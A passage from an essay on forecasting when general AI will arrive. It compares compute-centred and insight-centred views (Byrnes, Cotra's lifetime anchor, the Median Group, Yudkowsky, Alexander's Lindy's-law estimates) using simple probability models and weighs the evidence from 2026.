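T = max(t_with, min(t_without, T_idea))

t_with is the date when there is enough compute to build general AI with the missing idea, t_without is the date when there is enough to build it without the idea, and T_idea is the date when someone finds the idea. An insight-centred forecaster thinks t_without will never come, or is too far off to matter. A compute-centred forecaster expects it within a few decades at most. Putting the main positions in these terms shows that the two camps disagree about fewer things than their arguments suggest.

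### Byrnes: the compute is already here

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds an unusually pure version of the insight-centred view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which large language models (LLMs) lack, and that no amount of further training will give it to them. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. It lets people farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of this, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Since nobody knows how it works, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

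He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system as well as run it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that signals cross the brain's synapses at most about 10^14 times a second, while an RTX 4090 card performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP per second. Memory looks manageable too, because the essay estimates that a brain has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, far less than one might expect from 100 trillion synapses. A commenter objected that the brain's operations are highly sparse and that the estimate overlooks basic features of how GPUs run neural circuits. If so, a card might achieve only a small part of its rated speed. But there is plenty of room for error, since Grok 4's training run took about 190,000 times the roughly 2.6×10^21 FLOP that a card performs in a year at full speed.

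In the formula, then, t_with has already passed and t_without never arrives, so T = T_idea. Byrnes also thinks progress toward general AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. If so, cheaper compute would hardly speed up the search, and β, the exponent that links compute to the discovery hazard, is close to zero.

An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, but he counts wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin among the exceptions. He also notes that a mathematical proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. Several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, and one commenter on the essay took this as a sign that the choice of algorithm matters less than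 scale. Another replied that the rivals might share a limitation of the whole approach, which is what Byrnes would expect.

### The argument over the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor, one of the estimates in Cotra's 2020 report, comes close to this view. Cotra multiplied a brain's estimated computing power, 10^15 FLOP per second, by 30 years to get about 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $10 million in 2019. She then raised the estimate to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. Her central guess for that factor was a thousand, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

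Cotra gave the lifetime anchor low weight partly because many companies could already have paid for a training run of roughly the size it implies, and none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

Both arguments follow from the earlier formula for the chance that compute suffices, given that general AI doesn't exist yet. The formula is c(1 − p)/(1 − cp), where c is the chance that compute suffices before taking that absence into account and p is the chance that the necessary ideas are known. If c is 50%, the absence of general AI lowers it to 17% for someone like Cotra, who thinks the ideas are probably known and sets p at 80%. For Byrnes, p is zero, so c stays at 50%. The gap has probably widened since. Grok 4's training run used about half of Cotra's central figure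 of 10^27 FLOP, which includes the thousandfold allowance, and it had better algorithms than those of 2020. Anyone who believes the ideas are known should now think the lifetime anchor very unlikely, while Byrnes has no more reason to doubt it than before.

Byrnes also rejected the thousandfold allowance. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second already accounts for translating neurons into computer arithmetic, so a further allowance for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expected a good implementation to need less arithmetic than a simulated brain. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave might replace a loop of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm. This is a good reason to drop the automatic allowance, though he acknowledged that early, thrown-together versions might be wasteful.

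Even after the algorithm is found, engineers would need time to make it usable. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, to the billion-parameter GPT-2. Byrnes guessed three to six years for a brain-like algorithm, because much of the existing infrastructure would carry over. A forecaster can add this delay to T_idea.

The delay also helps make sense of his timeline, which in 2025 was "probably 5–25 years". If general AI arrived at the moment of discovery, that window would have at most a 53% chance under any constant discovery hazard. With a hazard of 8% a year followed by four years of engineering, the chance is 74%. So he seems to expect the discovery somewhat sooner than the running example's 5% hazard implies.

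### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, also treats ideas as the limit, but its model implies a far longer wait. The group defines insights as fundamental advances that let AI do more without using more resources. It listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. Users of the model then either state what fraction of the necessary insights researchers already have or accept a Pareto distribution, which leaves a good chance that most are still to come.

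According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the result is an 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100, and a median after the year 3000. A simple formula comes close to these figures. Let A be the number of years for which insights have been accumulating. If they keep coming at the same rate, the chance that general AI takes more than another t years is

[A / (A + t)]^a

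With A set to 77 years (1945 to 2022) and the exponent a set to 0.25, the chance of general AI is about 7.5% by 2050 and 16% by 2100, and the median date is 3177. An exponent that low is very pessimistic, because it implies an 84% chance that researchers have fewer than half of the insights they need.

Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be wrong in either direction. If researchers found the easy insights first, later ones will come more slowly, but if research keeps growing, they may come faster. The yearly number of AI papers has at times grown by about 11% a year. If the stock of insights grew at that rate instead of along a straight line, the same distribution would give a 23% chance of general AI within ten years, instead of about 3%. The historical fit supports the straight line, because insights kept accumulating at a steady rate even as the field expanded enormously after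 1945. But AI systems are now adding research labour much faster than universities ever did.

Counting insights has other problems. It gives each one equal weight, and whoever draws up the list has to decide which are significant. Nobody knows how many are needed, so most of the forecast comes from the assumed distribution rather than from the history. The model also leaves out compute, so in it more compute can neither speed up insights nor make up for missing ones. When Epoch AI's staff were asked how much they trusted each of five models, they gave this one an average weight of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's.

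### Yudkowsky: nobody knows how much compute is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report from another side. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) takes the form of a dialogue with earlier forecasters and with an imaginary Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the report. In it, Yudkowsky makes the date depend on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about AI, and the amount of computing power that each level of knowledge requires. General AI becomes possible when the first rises to meet the last:

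C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C is available compute, K is knowledge, and R is the compute needed for general AI with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot C, but they have no good measure of K and know almost nothing about R, so on this view a graph of C can't give them a date.

On this view, the brain is a poor basis for estimating R. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. A designer who knew enough could need much less computation than a brain uses, while one who knew nothing might have to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. He thought that gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, had already lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude from the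 evolutionary figure towards that of a single brain.

In Cotra's model, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that, at this rate, the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He found this absurd. The later finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale supports his objection, because it shows that an old method can fall further behind as compute increases.

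His imaginary opponents reasonably reply that even if someone finds a better method, the calculation should still show roughly how much compute would be enough without one. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the existing method would work at all. In the terms used here, they believe t_without is finite and he doubts it. They also object that he was inconsistent in calling their estimate both uninformative and too late. He grants the point and separates the two claims. He thinks the brain provides little evidence about when general AI will arrive, and he expects it sooner than they do for other reasons.

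A forecaster who doesn't know R can still state a probability, but it will be very sensitive to how fast new knowledge is assumed to reduce the compute required. Suppose the gap between available and required compute is equally likely to be anything up to 20 orders of magnitude, and hardware closes a quarter of an order each year. If new knowledge closes another tenth of an order a year, the chance of general AI within ten years is 18%. If it closes a whole order a year, the chance is 63%. Choosing between these rates requires predicting how much compute unknown discoveries will save, which is much the same problem as estimating a discovery hazard.

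Yudkowsky also made a prediction about t_without. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Progress has shown no such plateau, though later systems are not a clean test because they added new kinds of training and longer reasoning. Astral Codex Ten gives him credit for a different argument, that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s to produce general AI, people would find something faster first, so general AI would come before then either way. So far, deep learning has moved quickly enough that nobody has needed the alternative.

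### How long would a new idea take?

Many people expect a long wait for general AI because they think LLMs won't lead to it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* drew this conclusion with some relief, arguing that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's algorithm, and that there is no particular reason to expect success in the next five or ten years.

Another commenter replied with an argument about the price of compute. A training run of 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime, would have cost about $3 million at Cotra's 2019 price. It cost about $200,000 at the time of the comment and was expected to cost about $30,000 five years later. A laboratory with $10 million could therefore have paid for three such runs in 2019 and 50 at the time of the comment, and could pay for more than 300 five years after that. This is a case of gated discovery in which enough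 compute has only recently become available. If discovery depends on experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, researchers have only just been able to start the search in earnest, and the long history of failure is little evidence of how hard the search is.

The critic asked why the right scale should be a lifetime rather than something closer to the whole of evolution, which had far more data to work with than any one person. The defender gave evolution less weight because it is so inefficient, but agreed that a forecaster should allow for both. If the hazard of discovery is 5% a year once there is enough compute, and there are even odds that lifetime-scale experiments are enough, the chance of discovery within ten years is 20%. It would be 39% if lifetime-scale experiments were certain to be enough. The defender also estimated about a 20% chance of general AI within a decade if LLM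 progress fizzled out.

Byrnes can accept all of these prices and still infer little from them. If people can find the algorithm on toy models, the search could have started long ago, and a cheaper lifetime-scale run mainly makes the algorithm easier to use once it is found.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) relies less on compute. Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become general AI and asks how different the replacement has to be. Since the brain is itself a neural network, he thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. The missing idea would then be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning. He estimates when it will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the expected wait for something grows with the time already waited. In its usual form, the chance of waiting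 more than another t years is A/(A + t), where A is the time since the last comparable event. This formula gives the dates by which the idea has a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving, and both depend heavily on which past idea counts as comparable.

| Last idea of comparable size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
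| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander uses the two middle rows. A forecaster who expects an algorithm fundamentally unlike deep networks, as Byrnes assumed in 2021, might have to use the last row. Alexander treats the law's estimate as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI is starting to add to it.

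Alexander's formula is the Median Group's with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.25. The two also count from different starting dates, and together these differences put their forecasts centuries apart. If Alexander kept the transformer as his starting point but used the Median Group's exponent, the time to reach a 25% chance would rise from 3 years to 19, and the median from 9 years to 135. We can't determine the exponent from history, because a handful of past breakthroughs would fit either value.

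The argument also assumes that the next idea as big as the transformer will be the missing one, but Lindy's law at best estimates when such an idea will arrive. If that idea has only an even chance of being the right one, the chance of finding the missing idea within three years falls from 25% to about 13%.

Alexander also expects the search to speed up when it is needed. While LLMs keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If scaling stalled, they would try the proposals they already had, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume from where it had stopped. The new method would not have to wait for data centres, because companies have already done the scaling up that took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant took OpenAI's release of o1, a model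 that reasons at length before it answers, as a sign that the leading developers are willing to innovate when their existing methods bring diminishing returns.

This works well if the missing idea is among the proposals. That is plausible, given the earlier evidence that researchers may publish an important idea and never test it at scale. But o1 was an extension of LLMs, so it is better evidence of a willingness to modify the method than to replace it. If nobody has thought of the idea, a stall would leave the companies with a great deal of compute and nothing to run on it, and would probably frighten their investors.

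### Where the camps can agree

The joint model removes much of the dispute about hardware and ideas, because both sides can accept its formula and keep their own views. Byrnes doesn't need to dispute the growth of compute, and Cotra accepted that a breakthrough might be necessary in principle. She had explicitly set aside the assumptions behind his version of the lifetime anchor, and Byrnes wondered whether his conclusion was even a disagreement with her.

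Two forecasters might both put the discovery hazard at 5% a year, both think that present compute would be enough with the right idea, and disagree only about the prospects of LLMs. One is sure that LLMs will never lead to general AI, and so gives a 39% chance of it within ten years. The other thinks LLMs have a 50% chance of leading to it in that time, independently of any new idea, and so gives 70%. If LLM progress clearly ended tomorrow, the second would also say 39%.

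Something like this happened in the argument about lifetime-scale training. The critic worried that everyone seemed to expect general AI within about a decade even if the current wave of progress failed. When the defender explained that the estimated probability in that case was only about 20%, the critic was no longer sure they disagreed.

The need for a new idea doesn't by itself imply that general AI is far away. That conclusion also requires a low discovery hazard, meaning a low chance of finding the idea in any given year. The compute-centred camp also concludes too much when it treats the success of past trends as proof that no idea is missing.

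### What still divides them

After that, the camps still differ on the chance that existing methods will be enough, the discovery hazard, and how strongly compute raises that hazard. The table starts from an insight-centred forecaster's estimates and changes these three one at a time. In every row, present compute is enough for anyone who has the idea, and the two ways of reaching general AI are independent.

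| Forecaster | General AI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Insight-centred: 5% chance that existing methods get there, 2% discovery hazard, no effect of compute | 22% |
| Same, but a 50% chance that existing methods get there | 59% |
| Same as the first, but an 8% discovery hazard | 57% |
| Same as the first, but compute grows fourfold a year and β is 0.1 | 38% |
| All three changes together | 91% |

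People who believe in existing methods and people who expect a quick discovery make almost the same forecast here, but their forecasts would diverge if investment dried up. Existing methods would then be much less likely to produce general AI, while a researcher with a toy model could carry on as before. That is also why Byrnes thinks it only marginally helpful for governments to know where the big data centres are.

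The discovery hazard has the weakest evidence behind it. If we convert the views in this debate into discovery hazards, the highest is more than thirty times the lowest.

| View | Discovery hazard now | Chance of discovery within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median Group's model, approximately | 0.3% | 3% |
| Commenter's estimate if LLMs fizzle | about 2% | 20% |
| Running example | 5% | 39% |
| Lindy's law, counted from deep learning | 6% | 38% |
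| Hazard that fits Byrnes's 5 to 25 years | 8% | 55% |
| Lindy's law, counted from the transformer | 11% | 53% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The Median Group's row covers the arrival of all the remaining insights, the Lindy's law row covers only the next big one, and the commenter's row covers general AI itself. Under Lindy's law, the hazard also falls as the wait goes on, so the ten-year chances are lower than a constant hazard would give. Still, Byrnes, who thinks LLMs are a dead end, appears to expect the discovery sooner than the commenter who was defending the importance of compute, so someone's camp is a poor guide to how soon they expect the idea.

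AI itself may be raising the hazard. Byrnes expected LLMs to help with the search only as other research tools do, and compared them to PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the comparison now looks too modest. A tool that can help find such proofs might also help find a learning algorithm, although that search lacks a precise target like the statement of a conjecture.

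### Is an idea missing? The evidence in 2026

New evidence is arriving fastest on the chance that existing methods will be enough. Byrnes expected an answer "quite soon". His test for general AI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He thinks LLMs will never pass it.

He argues that nearly all of an LLM's power comes from imitating human text, which yields impressive abilities quickly but is naturally limited to what people already know. When the essay appeared, mathematics seemed to support him. One commenter who works a lot with mathematics wrote that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to prove anything nontrivial, its proof contained an error more than 95% of the time. AI has since produced proofs that show the limit is higher than he claimed, at least in mathematics.

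Ruthenis, another sceptic, argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that the training behind such results works only where a computer can check the answers, and that the skills it produces don't carry over to other fields. If this is right, even spectacular proofs are weak evidence that a model could run a company. METR's finding of weak judgment in otherwise fast-improving models fits this view. But the models had got better at designing evaluations within a year, so they are improving even at work a computer can't check.

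Learning on the job is a more specific candidate for what is missing. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a model can't gain learners' ability to learn by copying them, since the truth about a new subject may lie far outside anything the model can consider. Byrnes leaves open whether programmers could get round this with separate code that keeps retraining the model on new data. A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that the obstacle is mostly practical, because a company that releases a new model every couple of months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. If so, models may lack this ability because nobody has bothered to build it, not because an idea is missing.

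Researchers may also have found the missing idea already. Astral Codex Ten finds two real breaks in AI's trends: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when models learned to use more computation while answering. Alexander doesn't count the 2024 change as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. But an insight-centred forecaster in 2020 might well have named extended reasoning as what language models lacked, and could now reasonably say that researchers have found it.

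How far this evidence should move a forecaster who starts with even odds that an idea is missing depends on how likely the evidence would be in each case. Suppose progress like that of 2026 on checkable problems had a 90% chance if nothing is missing and a 60% chance if something is. The probability that an idea is missing would then fall from 50% to 40%, and in the running example the chance of general AI within ten years would rise only from 35% to 38%. Comparable progress on open-ended work would be much stronger evidence that nothing is missing. If it had the same 90% chance with nothing missing but only a 20% chance otherwise, the probability of a missing idea would fall from 50% to 18%.

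Continued failure would be informative too. One participant in these debates suggested that if LLMs have not come close to fully automating AI research by 2030 to 2032, people should become much more confident that a new paradigm is necessary. By then, in this view, developers will have run short of easily available data, and further scaling would take decades. If a forecaster starts at even odds that an idea is missing, and thinks existing methods would have had an 80% chance of meeting that deadline if none were, a failure should raise the forecaster's probability of a missing idea to 83%.
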